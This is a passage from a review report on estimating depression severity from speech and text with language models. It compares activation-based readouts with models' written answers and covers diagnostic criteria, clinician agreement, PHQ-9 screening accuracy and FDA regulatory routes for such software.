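*Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech* (Emden, Richter and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on ordinary speech. Once a week, an app asked German-speaking adults how they had felt over the past week, and they spoke freely for one to three minutes. The 284 participants recorded 3,151 of these spoken diaries. A structured interview had confirmed current or past depression in 128 participants, and the other 156 were healthy controls. Participants also filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, which is scored from 0 to 63, within a week of each diary.

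The researchers transcribed the diaries and ran them through embedding models, which are language models that turn a whole text into a single vector. The vector comes from the model's activations, so a score computed from it is a readout, but these models don't write answers to compare it with. Predictions from the best single model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, explained 34% of the variation in Beck scores among people whose diaries it had not been trained on. Combining it with another model raised this to 41%. The embeddings passed one of the simplest checks on a probe by beating word frequencies, which explained 19%. Features of the sound added little.

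Part of this success came from telling patients apart from healthy people. When Emden and colleagues used only people with a history of depression, the best model explained 20% of the variation. That figure is more relevant to a psychiatrist, whose patients are mostly ill already.

Errors for individuals were large. About 95% of Qwen's predictions fell within roughly 12.5 points of the person's own score. Someone with a predicted score of 16 (mild depression) could easily have an own score of 5 (minimal) or 27 (moderate). The predictions also tended to be too low for severely depressed people.

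Tracking one person over time worked worst. For people with at least ten diaries, the researchers trained personal models to detect when symptoms worsened from one week to the next. The models performed close to chance for rises of at least three or five points and only modestly better for rises of seven or more. So a readout can rank a group of people reasonably well and still be of little use for following a patient through treatment.

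The diaries may contain the same kind of clue as the interviewer's questions in DAIC-WOZ. When the researchers sorted the diaries by topic, the topic with the highest Beck scores included psychiatrists, clinics and changes of medication. A model that relied on mentions of treatment would predict high scores for many of these people, including some who were getting better.

### What written answers and fine-tuned models achieve

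A readout needs to beat good alternatives, which have improved quickly. *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models on 541 recorded interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. Trained research assistants had conducted each interview to score the MADRS, so every item had a rating.

How the researchers asked for the score mattered as much as which model they used. When they asked for a total from the whole transcript, Qwen 2.5 72B was off by 5.5 points out of 60 on average. When they asked about each item separately and added up the answers, the error fell to 3.8. For QwQ 32B, it fell from 21.1 to 4.0. A researcher who compared a readout with QwQ's direct total would have found a very large advantage for the readout, due more to the prompt than to the activations.

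*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) raises the same worry about PHQ-8 scores. The researchers instructed models either to rate only what a participant explicitly reported or to use every cue, including tone and the subjects a participant avoided. They also varied whether a model was given the whole dialogue or only one speaker's words. If the title is right, comparing a readout with a model's answers to a single prompt can't show that the readout beats the model's answers in general.

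Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, trained a much smaller German model to score nine MADRS items. They left out the item for visible sadness because a transcript can't show it. The model's average error was 0.83 points on a scale of 0 to 6, compared with 1.70 for always guessing the mean. Depending on the item, 79% to 88% of its scores were within one point of the reference, but only 35% to 49% matched it exactly.

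These results cover 65 interviews with patients and 61 that the researchers generated artificially to fill gaps in the range of scores. An artificial interview written to match a given score may reflect that score more clearly than a real interview would, so accuracy for real patients could be lower.

Weber and colleagues' model computes its scores from its activations through a final regression step rather than writing them as text, so in a broad sense it is also a readout. Unlike with a Symptom Vector, they retrained the whole model to produce the score, which changed the activations. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar system, a version of Qwen 3.5 27B trained to predict PHQ-9 totals from people's therapy conversations with an AI. For 422 users outside the training set, its predictions correlated with the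 real totals at 0.67. The AUC was 0.88, and it stayed above 0.80 for every PHQ-9 cut-off between 3 and 24.

Some of that model's training labels came from other models. One estimated scores for 521 conversations, and another, which the researchers trained in stages, estimated scores for 1,892 more. The final system may therefore have learned mistakes from a model's written answers, even though it produces its own scores another way.

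Both MADRS studies also have criterion overlap, because the interviewers asked the MADRS questions. The therapy conversations are a harder test, so a correlation of 0.67 there may be more impressive than a higher one from replies to PHQ-9 questions.

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka et al., 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers. The clinicians watched videos of a trained actor playing patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia, while the models received only transcripts. Both rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable. A panel of three experts supplied the reference ratings.

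GPT-5.1 was right on 72% of ratings and the average clinician on 68%. The difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the three interviews after correction for multiple tests. The researchers picked GPT-5.1 because it had done best on these same interviews, which slightly inflates its score. All ten models averaged 61% under the same conditions.

In *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to estimate PHQ-9 scores from essays by 955 people about whether they had been depressed. Two experts rated 209 of the essays. For those 209, GPT-4's totals correlated with the writers' own scores at 0.70 and with the experts' at about 0.81. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.83.

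The table shows the main results, including what each study scored and what it compared those scores against. The measures differ too much to rank the methods.

| Study | Sample | Reference measure | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onysk and Huys, original version, answers | 422 people recruited online | Matching multiple-choice items, including the PHQ-9 | Replies to questions based on the PHQ-9 | Correlations of 0.52 to 0.84 |
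| Onysk and Huys, original version, suicidality | 97 people held out for the readout | Self-rated suicidality | The same replies, none prompted by a question on suicide | Readout 0.499, answers 0.547 |
| Merzougui and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 47 test interviews | PHQ-8 score of 10 or more | Interviews with a virtual interviewer | F1 of 0.74 for the probe, 0.78 for answers |
| Li, Li and Gao | About 1,090 test posts | Annotators' risk levels | Reddit posts | F1 of 0.837 for the probe, 0.824 for answers |
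| Emden and colleagues | 284 adults, 3,151 diaries | Beck Depression Inventory | Free speech about the past week | Readout explained 34% of variation, or 20% in the depression group with its best model |
| Weber and colleagues | 65 real and 61 artificial interviews | Nine MADRS items | Answers to MADRS questions | Fine-tuned model off by 0.83 points per item |
| Kebe and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B | 277 inpatients, 541 interviews | MADRS total | MADRS interviews | Answers off by 3.8 points out of 60 |
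| *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* | 422 test users | PHQ-9 total | Therapy conversations with an AI | Fine-tuned model correlated at 0.67 |
| Ganesan and colleagues | 209 essay writers | PHQ-9 total | Essays on whether the writer was depressed | Answers correlated at 0.70 |
| Lenz and colleagues | Three simulated interviews | Expert panel | Transcripts for models, video for clinicians | GPT-5.1 right on 72% of ratings, clinicians on 68% |

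### GPT-4's schema of depression

Ganesan and colleagues use "schema" to mean the way GPT-4 connects symptoms with one another. They inferred the schema from the model's answers. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4's activations, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same connections exist inside the model.

GPT-4 first scored the symptoms it found stated in an essay, quoting the relevant words, and then estimated scores for the rest. Ganesan and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of symptoms, both in GPT-4's scores and in the writers' own PHQ-9 answers. Most correlations were about equally strong in both. However, slowed or restless movement correlated more strongly with the other symptoms in GPT-4's scores than in the writers' answers, and suicidal thoughts correlated more weakly.

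They also used regression to examine how GPT-4 estimated symptoms that a writer hadn't mentioned. It relied mostly on low mood and loss of interest. For example, if a writer mentioned loss of interest but not low mood, the loss of interest strongly influenced GPT-4's estimate of low mood. Almost any stated symptom raised its estimate of fatigue, but stated fatigue had little effect on its other estimates.

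GPT-4's scores agreed better with the writers' own when the writers stated a symptom, by 0.18 on average and by at least 0.25 for suicidal thoughts. Evidence like this leads researchers such as Zhu and colleagues to look inside models. If GPT-4 underestimates suicidality in its answers, its activations may hold a better estimate.

A simpler explanation is that many people with suicidal thoughts probably didn't write about them. On this symptom, GPT-4's correlation with the experts, who had read the same essays, was 0.32 higher than its correlation with the writers. The experts also agreed with GPT-4 more than with the writers. If the thoughts aren't in the essay, a readout could only guess at them from other symptoms.

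Researchers could help separate the two explanations by training a probe on an open model's activations to predict the writers' suicidality answers, then testing it on essays that never mention suicide. If the probe beat the model's written answers, the experts, and a prediction from the writers' other eight PHQ-9 answers, the activations would contain information missing from both the experts' judgments and the model's written answers. Ganesan and colleagues plan to release their data, so others could try this. Newer models won't necessarily solve the problem by themselves, since GPT-5's answers agreed with the writers' slightly less well than GPT-4's did.

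### When activations could beat an answer

The text sets a limit on both methods. Let $S$ be a patient's symptoms, $T$ the text, $H$ all the activations the model computes from the text and the question, and $A$ its answer. If the model knows nothing about the patient except the text, then

$$I(S;A) \le I(S;H) \le I(S;T)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The activations can't reveal more about the patient than the text does, and the answer can't reveal more than the activations.

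This guarantees that a readout can be at least as good as an answer only when the readout uses the full set of activations. In practice, a readout usually takes one layer and averages over tokens or replies, which loses information. It also has to learn from limited data. Both problems could explain why the readout of suicidality from Mistral-7B did no better than the model's answers.

The timing of the recording may matter too. Onysk and Huys recorded activations after the participant's reply, before the model had seen any question about suicidality. Li, Li and Gao asked the model about a particular level of risk and recorded activations just before it answered. The model needs the relevant details at that point, which may explain why the probe did better in that study. One success and one failure on different data can't establish that timing matters, but it would be easy to test by recording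 at both points.

Activations can add the most when the model's answer summarizes them crudely. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026), researchers gave 11 open models 678 interview transcripts from 373 people and asked whether each person was at high risk. The best model was right 80% of the time. It correctly classified 93% of the high-risk cases but only 58% of the others, often because it mistook ordinary experiences for symptoms.

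Yet models' ratings of how severe each symptom was agreed fairly well with the researchers' ratings (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The models may have lost useful information between rating the symptoms and reaching a verdict. A probe might recover it, but so might a better cut-off applied to the model's own severity ratings, which a hospital could use with a commercial model whose activations it can't see.

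Caution may also cause a gap between what a model represents and what it answers. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the expert panel on 84 ratings. In 28 of these, it rated a symptom as not assessable when the experts had judged it absent. The model may have represented the symptom as absent but given a more cautious answer. Or it may have lacked the information to judge, since the experts could have relied on something in the patient's manner. Researchers could test for the first possibility in an open model that shows the same pattern.

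A readout doesn't have to beat the answer to be worth having. It could do slightly worse and still help if it made different mistakes. Suppose $r_a$ is the answer's correlation with patients' scores, $r_h$ the readout's, and $r_{ah}$ their correlation with each other. The best weighted combination of the two explains a share of the variation equal to

$$R^2 = \frac{r_a^2 + r_h^2 - 2\,r_a r_h r_{ah}}{1 - r_{ah}^2}$$

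For suicidality, Mistral-7B's answers correlate with patients' scores at 0.547, and the readout does at 0.499. If the answers and the readout correlate with each other at 0.9, combining them gives 0.547, so the readout adds nothing. If they correlate at only 0.5, combining them gives 0.61, a real improvement. Any study that tests both methods could report the correlation between them without further testing.

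Lenz and colleagues show that combining raters who make different mistakes can improve accuracy, though they combined GPT-5.1 with clinicians, not with a readout. Clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there, while GPT-5.1 tended to withhold judgement. In a simulation, the researchers paired clinicians and let GPT-5.1 settle their disagreements. For depression, GPT-5.1's decisions were right 27 percentage points more often than picking one of the two clinicians at random, compared with 21 points for a board-certified clinician's decisions. For schizophrenia, the board-certified clinician did better than GPT-5.1. A readout and an answer come from the same model and the same text, so their mistakes are likely to be more alike than those of clinicians and GPT-5.1.

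A fair comparison also has to give both methods the same data. Probes are trained on hundreds of patients' scores, which prompted models often don't get. Researchers should at least fit the model's answers to those same scores, for example with a regression that corrects for a tendency to rate too high. Otherwise, a probe can match patients' scores more closely just because it was trained on the scale.

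No published clinical study seems to have shown that a probe can find at-risk patients whom the same model's answers missed. The five additional Reddit posts about suicide attempts come closest. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) collected text that would suit such a study from 766 people, who donated their ChatGPT conversations and filled in the PHQ-8; 195 scored 10 or more. Hardly any of that text would have come from questionnaire items. With the donors' permission, researchers could run the messages through an open model, ask it for PHQ-8 scores, train a probe on some of the donors, and test whether the probe improves on the model's answers for the rest.

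## How far is a symptom readout from a diagnosis?

Even a readout that exactly reproduced every patient's PHQ-9 total would not be enough to diagnose depression, because a diagnosis also depends on whether the symptoms disrupt the person's life and whether something else explains them. Determining this can require knowing about events from years earlier.

### From symptoms to a diagnosis

UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) requires five symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also occur in the same two weeks, most of them nearly every day, and together be a change from how the person was before. They must cause significant distress or interfere with work, relationships or another important part of life.

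The clinician must then rule out other explanations. Drugs and physical illnesses can produce the same symptoms, and the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Major Depressive Episode/Disorder Comparison* (2016) gives an underactive thyroid as an example. A psychotic disorder might explain the episode better. Someone who has ever had a manic or hypomanic episode, a period of abnormally high mood and energy, usually has bipolar disorder instead, unless a drug or an illness caused that episode.

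A woman might say at her first appointment, "I've had no energy since the spring. I wake at four and can't get back to sleep, I've gone off my food, and I read every email three times. I've stopped going to choir. It's not like me. Last summer I repainted the whole house in a week, on three hours' sleep a night."

| The diagnosis requires | What her words offer a readout | What the clinician still has to find out |
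|---|---|---|
| Low mood or loss of interest | She has stopped going to choir | Whether she has lost interest in singing, and whether she feels low |
| At least five symptoms | Fatigue, poor sleep, poor appetite, poor concentration | Whether she has a fifth, such as guilt or suicidal thoughts |
| The same two weeks, nearly every day | "Since the spring", but only about her energy | How often each problem occurs and whether they overlap |
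| A change from before | "It's not like me" | What she is usually like, ideally from someone who knows her |
| Distress or impairment | Trouble with emails | How she is coping at work and at home |
| No drug or illness as the cause | Nothing | Her medicines, drinking and medical history, and perhaps a blood test |
| No psychotic disorder that explains it better | Nothing | Whether she has had delusions or hallucinations |
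| No past mania or hypomania | The week of painting | How she felt and behaved that week, and whether others noticed |

A readout that detected every symptom she mentions would count four, one fewer than the diagnosis requires. The diagnosis may also depend on why she stopped going to choir. It requires low mood or loss of interest, and she hasn't said that she feels low. If she would love to sing but is too tired to go, she hasn't lost interest either. Zhu and colleagues count poor concentration as a mood symptom, so her trouble with emails could raise her mood score even if she had neither low mood nor loss of interest.

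The week of painting may matter most, but a depression readout is unlikely to flag it as possible hypomania. The words about sleep might raise her somatic score, while the energy in the rest of the sentence might lower the passage's overall depression score. If she was hypomanic that week, she probably has bipolar disorder, and an antidepressant alone could be the wrong treatment. Developers could build a separate readout for mania, but it would have worked here only because she happened to mention the house.

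Part of a diagnosis depends on clinical judgement, which more accurate symptom scores wouldn't replace. If a patient's husband died in the spring, for example, the DSM-5 leaves the clinician to decide whether she has depression as well as grief, based on her history and on how people in her culture express loss.

### Symptoms that patients don't voice

Slowed or restless movement counts towards the diagnosis only if other people can see it. A patient's remark that "I feel like I'm wading through mud" doesn't meet that criterion on its own, although a readout would probably score it as a symptom. A readout of a transcript can also miss symptoms that a clinician could count, such as when a patient paces the room throughout an interview without mentioning it, or looks tearful but denies being sad. For these symptoms, developers would need video or a clinician's observations as the reference.

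Other facts come out only if someone asks. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained one of two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on simulated interviews. Psychiatrists then played patients in typed interviews with both versions. They held back important facts, such as physical symptoms or suicidal thoughts, until the model had built some rapport and asked the right questions.

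The trained version typically took 60 turns and the original version eight. Other psychiatrists, who didn't know which version they were judging, rated the trained version's list of possible diagnoses favourably in 68.3% of interviews, compared with 33.3% for the original. Training changed more than the number of questions, so the extra questions may not explain the whole gain. Even the trained version left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated interviews. No method, including reading activations, could recover the answers to those unasked questions from the transcripts.

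Concealed suicidal thoughts are the most dangerous case. Schmidgall and colleagues also tested both versions on 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The trained version treated an acute risk as less urgent than it was in 12.9% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the original. Some failures occurred because the model didn't ask the questions that would have uncovered a hidden crisis. Software that checks replies for harmful text can't catch these failures, because the replies contain nothing harmful.

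A readout might help here by prompting the clinician to ask a question. If a patient talks about work in a way that raises a hopelessness score, the software could suggest that the clinician ask about suicide. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to see the prompts or not, and comparing how many patients in each group disclose suicidal thoughts.

Checking the suicidality score is harder because the reference standard also depends on what patients choose to reveal. If a woman hides her suicidal plans from the research interviewer, she is recorded as not suicidal, so a readout that correctly flagged her would count as a false alarm and one that missed her would count as correct. Studies could reduce this problem by adding an anonymous questionnaire or by following patients long enough to record later suicide attempts.

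### One diagnosis, many combinations of symptoms

The diagnosis is itself an uncertain target. Two people with major depression may share only one of the nine symptoms, according to *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems*. *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015) found 1,030 symptom combinations among 3,703 STAR*D patients. The most common combination accounted for only 1.8% of patients, and 501 occurred in just one patient each.

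The number of symptom combinations depends on how finely researchers divide the symptoms. Nine symptoms that are each present or absent allow only 512 combinations, so the STAR*D total of 1,030 must involve splitting some of them, for example by counting insomnia and oversleeping separately. *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample* didn't split them. It found 167 combinations among people who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9, and eight of these combinations covered 55.6% of the people. A quarter of the people had all nine symptoms. Depression still varies by this count, but much less than the STAR*D figure suggests.

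This variety makes the diagnosis a poor label for training a readout. A probe trained to predict it will learn whatever most diagnosed patients share, which may be general distress, and could miss people with unusual combinations of symptoms. Researchers also can't validate a readout for each combination, since STAR*D had fewer than four patients per combination. They would do better to validate each symptom score separately, in a sample where the symptom occurs with many different others. If everyone with insomnia also feels low, nobody can tell whether the insomnia score detects insomnia or low mood.

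Which STAR*D patients count as depressed depends on the method. Clinicians diagnosed the patients using a checklist based on the DSM-IV, an earlier edition of the manual. When *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* applied the criteria for a depressive episode to a symptom scale, only 2,498 of 3,717 patients met them. A readout could match one definition well and the other badly, so a validation study has to specify which it used.

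### Scales that cover different symptoms

Using a severity score as the target avoids a yes-or-no diagnosis, but severity scales differ in which symptoms they cover. *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2016) compared seven common depression scales and found 52 different symptoms among them. Only 12% of the symptoms appeared in all seven scales, and 40% appeared in just one.

The study measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of symptoms two scales share divided by the number that appear in either. If one scale covers 12 symptoms, another covers 15, and they share seven, the index is 7/20, or 0.35. The average across the seven scales was 0.36. *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires* later used a GPT model to decide which items meant the same thing, and got an average of 0.574 for adult depression questionnaires. Both averages are well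 below 1, the value for two scales that cover the same symptoms, but the true overlap is debatable because it depends on how readily someone treats "tired" and "slowed down" as one symptom.

Scales can disagree even when they cover the same criteria. *Speaking a More Consistent Language When Discussing Severe Depression* (Zimmerman, Martinez and colleagues, 2014) describes three questionnaires that all assess the DSM-IV criteria but differ markedly in how many patients they class as severely depressed. A readout calibrated to one of them would adopt that questionnaire's definition of severe depression.

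*Depression sum-scores don't add up* recommends trusting only results that hold across several scales. A readout should therefore be tested against at least one scale that patients fill in and one that clinicians rate. *A factor analytic comparison of three commonly used depression scales*, a study of 1,014 inpatients, concluded that the two kinds of rating complement each other and that patients' ratings may reflect a distinct aspect of the illness. A readout of a patient's words might match the patient's ratings more closely than the clinician's.

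### Clinicians who disagree

Before publishing the DSM-5, researchers tested how often two clinicians would give the same patient the same diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes how the clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The researchers measured agreement with kappa:

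$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of patients on whom the clinicians agree, and $p_e$ is the share on whom they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means it is perfect.

For major depression in adults, kappa was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. Kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder was 0.67, so the low figure for depression wasn't just a result of the study's design. About 30% of patients at these sites had major depression. At that rate, a kappa of 0.28 means that the clinicians agreed on about 70% of patients, compared with 58% expected by chance. When one clinician diagnosed depression, the other did so about half the time.

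The researchers blame the variety of symptoms and the number of patients with several disorders. One clinician might give a traumatized patient four diagnoses, while another might attribute all the symptoms to the trauma. Agreement is better with structured interviews. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites kappas of 0.61 to 0.81 for versions of the SCID, though some of this advantage may come from studies in which two people rate the same interview.

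Low agreement limits how accurate any readout can look. Suppose that each patient really is or isn't depressed, and that two equally accurate clinicians make independent mistakes. A perfect readout would then correlate with one clinician's diagnosis at only

$$\sqrt{\kappa} = \sqrt{0.28} \approx 0.53$$

A readout that scored much higher than 0.53 would probably have learned that clinician's habits. Diagnoses from ordinary medical records are therefore a weak reference standard, even if a developer collects many thousands of them. Data from a few hundred patients who each had two structured interviews would be more useful, and the agreement between the interviewers would show how much accuracy to expect.

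The criteria may also change. In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association announced proposals for the next DSM (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). WBHM (2026) reports that the new manual will be online and easier to update, but has no firm timeline yet. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), the redesign would add symptom dimensions, daily functioning, social context and biological measures. If developers record each symptom separately, they could recalculate a diagnosis under new rules instead of starting again, as they would have to with only a yes-or-no label.

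### The PHQ-9 as a benchmark

The PHQ-9 sets a practical standard because it costs almost nothing and takes a few minutes. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. The table gives the questionnaire's accuracy at a cut-off score of 10 against three kinds of reference interview.

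| Reference interview | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured, for trained clinicians | 85% | 85% | 0.90 |
| Fully structured, for lay interviewers | 64% | 88% | 0.84 |
| MINI, a brief structured interview | 74% | 89% | 0.88 |

Sensitivity differs by 21 percentage points between the first two rows, although the cut-off is the same. Negeri and colleagues think interviews without clinical judgement label too many people as depressed, so the PHQ-9 appears to miss them. A readout checked against one kind of interview can't fairly be compared with a PHQ-9 checked against another. The best study would give the same patients both tests and a semi-structured interview.

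These studies excluded people from psychiatric clinics and people already known to have symptoms of depression, because screening is meant to find unrecognized cases. Some still included patients who already had a diagnosis or were in treatment. When Negeri and colleagues removed those patients, specificity against semi-structured interviews rose to 89%. Readout studies should also check how their results change without such patients, especially since patients in treatment tend to talk about their treatment.

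Most of the interviews also checked only for a current depressive episode. Deciding whether the episode is part of major depression or bipolar disorder takes further questions, so even a readout as accurate as the PHQ-9 would not be enough to diagnose the woman who painted her house.

### What a flag would mean

Zhu and colleagues' AUC of 0.789 comes from passages, not patients, but it is useful for showing what such an AUC would mean in a clinic. Suppose that patients' scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for people with depression and one for everyone else. The distance $d$ between the centres, in standard deviations, is

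$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.789) \approx 1.14$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With a cut-off halfway between the centres, sensitivity and specificity are both $\Phi(d/2)$, or about 0.715.

In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have depression, this cut-off flags about 72 of the 100 and 257 of the other 900. Only 72 of the 329 flagged patients have depression, a positive predictive value of 22%. The PHQ-9, with 85% sensitivity and specificity, would flag 85 patients with depression and 135 without, for a positive predictive value of 39%.

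A higher cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more patients with depression. If the clinic accepts false alarms in only 5% of healthy patients, the score flags 45 of them, and the positive predictive value rises to 40%. But it detects only about 31 of the 100 patients with depression.

Rare outcomes make the problem much worse. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 50 will attempt suicide in the next year, and a readout predicts this with the same AUC. At the halfway cut-off, it would miss about 14 of the 50 and flag the other 36, along with 2,836 patients who will not make an attempt. Just over 1% of the flagged patients would make an attempt, so clinicians would follow up about 80 people for each one who does. A much better test, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, would flag 45 of the 50 and 995 others, a positive predictive value of about 4%.

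Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. A clinician can reasonably ask 80 patients a few careful questions to find one who is in danger, but could not defend sending all 80 to hospital. Asking more patients also doesn't guarantee that more of them get better. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one randomized trial comparing depression screening using the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 with no screening. It found no benefit, but only 7% of participants screened positive, too few for a firm conclusion.

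### Tracking symptoms instead

Supporters of readouts can answer that diagnosis is the wrong goal. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, argue that sad mood, insomnia, poor concentration and suicidal thoughts differ in important ways, including their biology, so adding them up discards information. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* attributes the field's slow progress largely to grouping patients with such different symptoms together. Clinicians already adjust treatment to a patient's particular symptoms, according to the report on the DSM-5 field trials. On this view, a chart showing that a patient's sleep has improved but her mood hasn't is more useful than a diagnosis she received months ago.

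The 1,030 symptom combinations found in STAR*D are a good argument for measuring symptoms separately, but they don't by themselves favour a readout. They came from symptoms that patients reported one by one. A questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 also gives nine separate scores, and the detail is lost only when someone adds them up. A readout would have to offer something more, such as a score for a symptom the questionnaire leaves out, or weekly scores for patients who won't keep filling in forms.

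Tracking makes most sense for a patient whom a clinician has already diagnosed, because the questions about mania, drugs and physical illness have answers by then. The main requirement is that real changes exceed the noise. If scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of $s$, and retesting unchanged patients gives a correlation of $r$, the smallest change that stands out from noise is about

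$$1.96\sqrt{2}\;s\sqrt{1-r}$$

Only about 5% of unchanged patients will show a larger difference. If $s$ is 10 points and $r$ is 0.90, a patient's score has to move by about 9 points before anyone should take the change seriously. If $r$ is 0.70, it has to move by about 15. Detecting change is hard in practice. Emden and colleagues' personal models, which used voice diaries, could barely detect a worsening of three to five points on the Beck inventory.

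A tracking study would therefore need repeated recordings of the same patients, with a clinician rating each symptom every time. It should include people whose sleep improves before their mood and people whose mood improves first. If all of every patient's symptoms improved together, a single distress score would track their recovery as well as a set of symptom scores.

Choosing a treatment requires stronger evidence. *Depression Dimensions* cites preliminary findings that some groups of symptoms predict a poor response to antidepressants, but a symptom can predict a poor response without helping to choose a drug. Suppose drug A helps 60% of patients without insomnia and 40% of those with it, while drug B helps 50% and 30%, respectively. Insomnia predicts a worse result on either drug, but drug A is the better choice for both groups. An insomnia score would guide the choice only if drug B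 worked better for one of the groups.

Researchers could look for such a pattern by computing patients' readouts before randomly assigning them to one of two treatments. If they found one, they would need a second trial comparing clinicians who choose treatments using the readout with clinicians who use a symptom questionnaire. Clinicians in both groups should ask about past mania first, because a detailed profile of the choir singer's fatigue and insomnia could still lead to the wrong drug.

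## What would medical device regulators need to see?

Tracking symptoms requires different evidence from diagnosing depression, and regulators make much the same distinction, starting with what a company says its product is for. With some exceptions, American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Two companies could therefore sell identical code for different purposes, and only one would need the FDA's permission.

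A company could build a program that runs transcripts of appointments through Gemma-3 and reports scores for mood, somatic symptoms and suicidality. It could sell the program as a research tool, as an aid for monitoring patients already diagnosed with depression, or as a diagnostic test.

### One program with three labels

A research tool isn't a device if scientists use it only to sort or compare transcripts. But the company can't secure this status just by labeling the tool "for research only". The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a background paper for a meeting of outside advisers, explains that a product's design and distribution can also show its intended use. If the company sold subscriptions to clinics and displayed the scores next to patients' prescriptions, the label would do little to establish that the tool was only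 for research. A trial that used the scores to decide which participants needed urgent care would probably have to follow the rules for investigational devices.

The program would meet the FDA's definition of a mental health diagnostic even if the company sold it only as an aid for tracking symptoms. The definition covers any device "intended to contribute to the assessment, evaluation, monitoring, or diagnosis of a patient".

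The FDA regulates some devices that measure symptoms without reporting a diagnosis. In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the agency's Jay Gupta describes computerized attention tests that measure symptoms related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) but don't report whether a patient has it. A readout that reported only symptom scores would be in a similar position.

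| Label | What the company claims | Likely status in the US | What a study would need to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tool | The program sorts transcripts for scientists | Not a device, if nobody uses the scores in patients' care | Nothing for the FDA |
| Monitoring aid | It shows clinicians how a diagnosed patient's symptoms are changing | A device, unless it qualifies as exempt decision support | Scores change when clinicians' ratings of the same patient change |
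| Diagnostic test | It estimates whether a patient has major depression | A device | Scores agree with diagnostic interviews in people without a known diagnosis |

Evidence for one labeled use may be useless for another. A company with results like those Emden and colleagues got from voice diaries would have some evidence for a screening test but almost none for a monitoring aid.

### Routes to the American market

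The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with more controls for higher-risk devices. There are three main routes to market. For a low- or moderate-risk device, a company can file a 510(k) notification, in which it argues that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. If no similar device exists, the company can request a De Novo classification, which creates a new type of device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on comparison to an earlier product.

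The first depression readout would probably need the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new types of device. The FDA can then set special controls that both the first readout and later products of its type must meet. Gupta's examples of these controls include software validation, clinical performance testing and a plan for managing performance after release. Later companies could use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with the first readout.

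Autism diagnosis aids (21 CFR 882.1491) are the best precedent for the diagnostic label. The FDA created this device category in 2021 after a De Novo review of Canvas Dx. The aids analyse data about a child and give a clinician a statistical estimate of whether the child has autism. By November 2025 the FDA had authorized two of them, both available only on prescription. A depression readout could likewise give an estimate to a clinician, who would make the diagnosis. It probably couldn't use an autism aid as its point of comparison, because the condition, patients and data differ.

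Kintsugi, a company that looks for signs of depression and anxiety in people's voices, has a tool closer in purpose to the readout. Its chief executive, Grace Chang, told the advisers that the company had run large clinical trials and was preparing a De Novo submission, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Chang said the company had checked its voice measures against structured clinical interviews in blinded trials. Kintsugi's tool relies on the sound of speech rather than its meaning, so its results wouldn't validate a readout of the words. But the trials and planned submission suggest what one company thought it would need to support a claim that its tool detects depression in ordinary conversation.

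Chang also complained about how long start-ups wait for decisions. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, called the 510(k) route inappropriate for AI mental health tools and said the other two routes should require randomized trials. Her argument for randomized trials is stronger for treatments than for tests, since a study can measure a test's accuracy without randomizing anyone. It would still apply to a readout whose maker claimed that using it improves patients' health.

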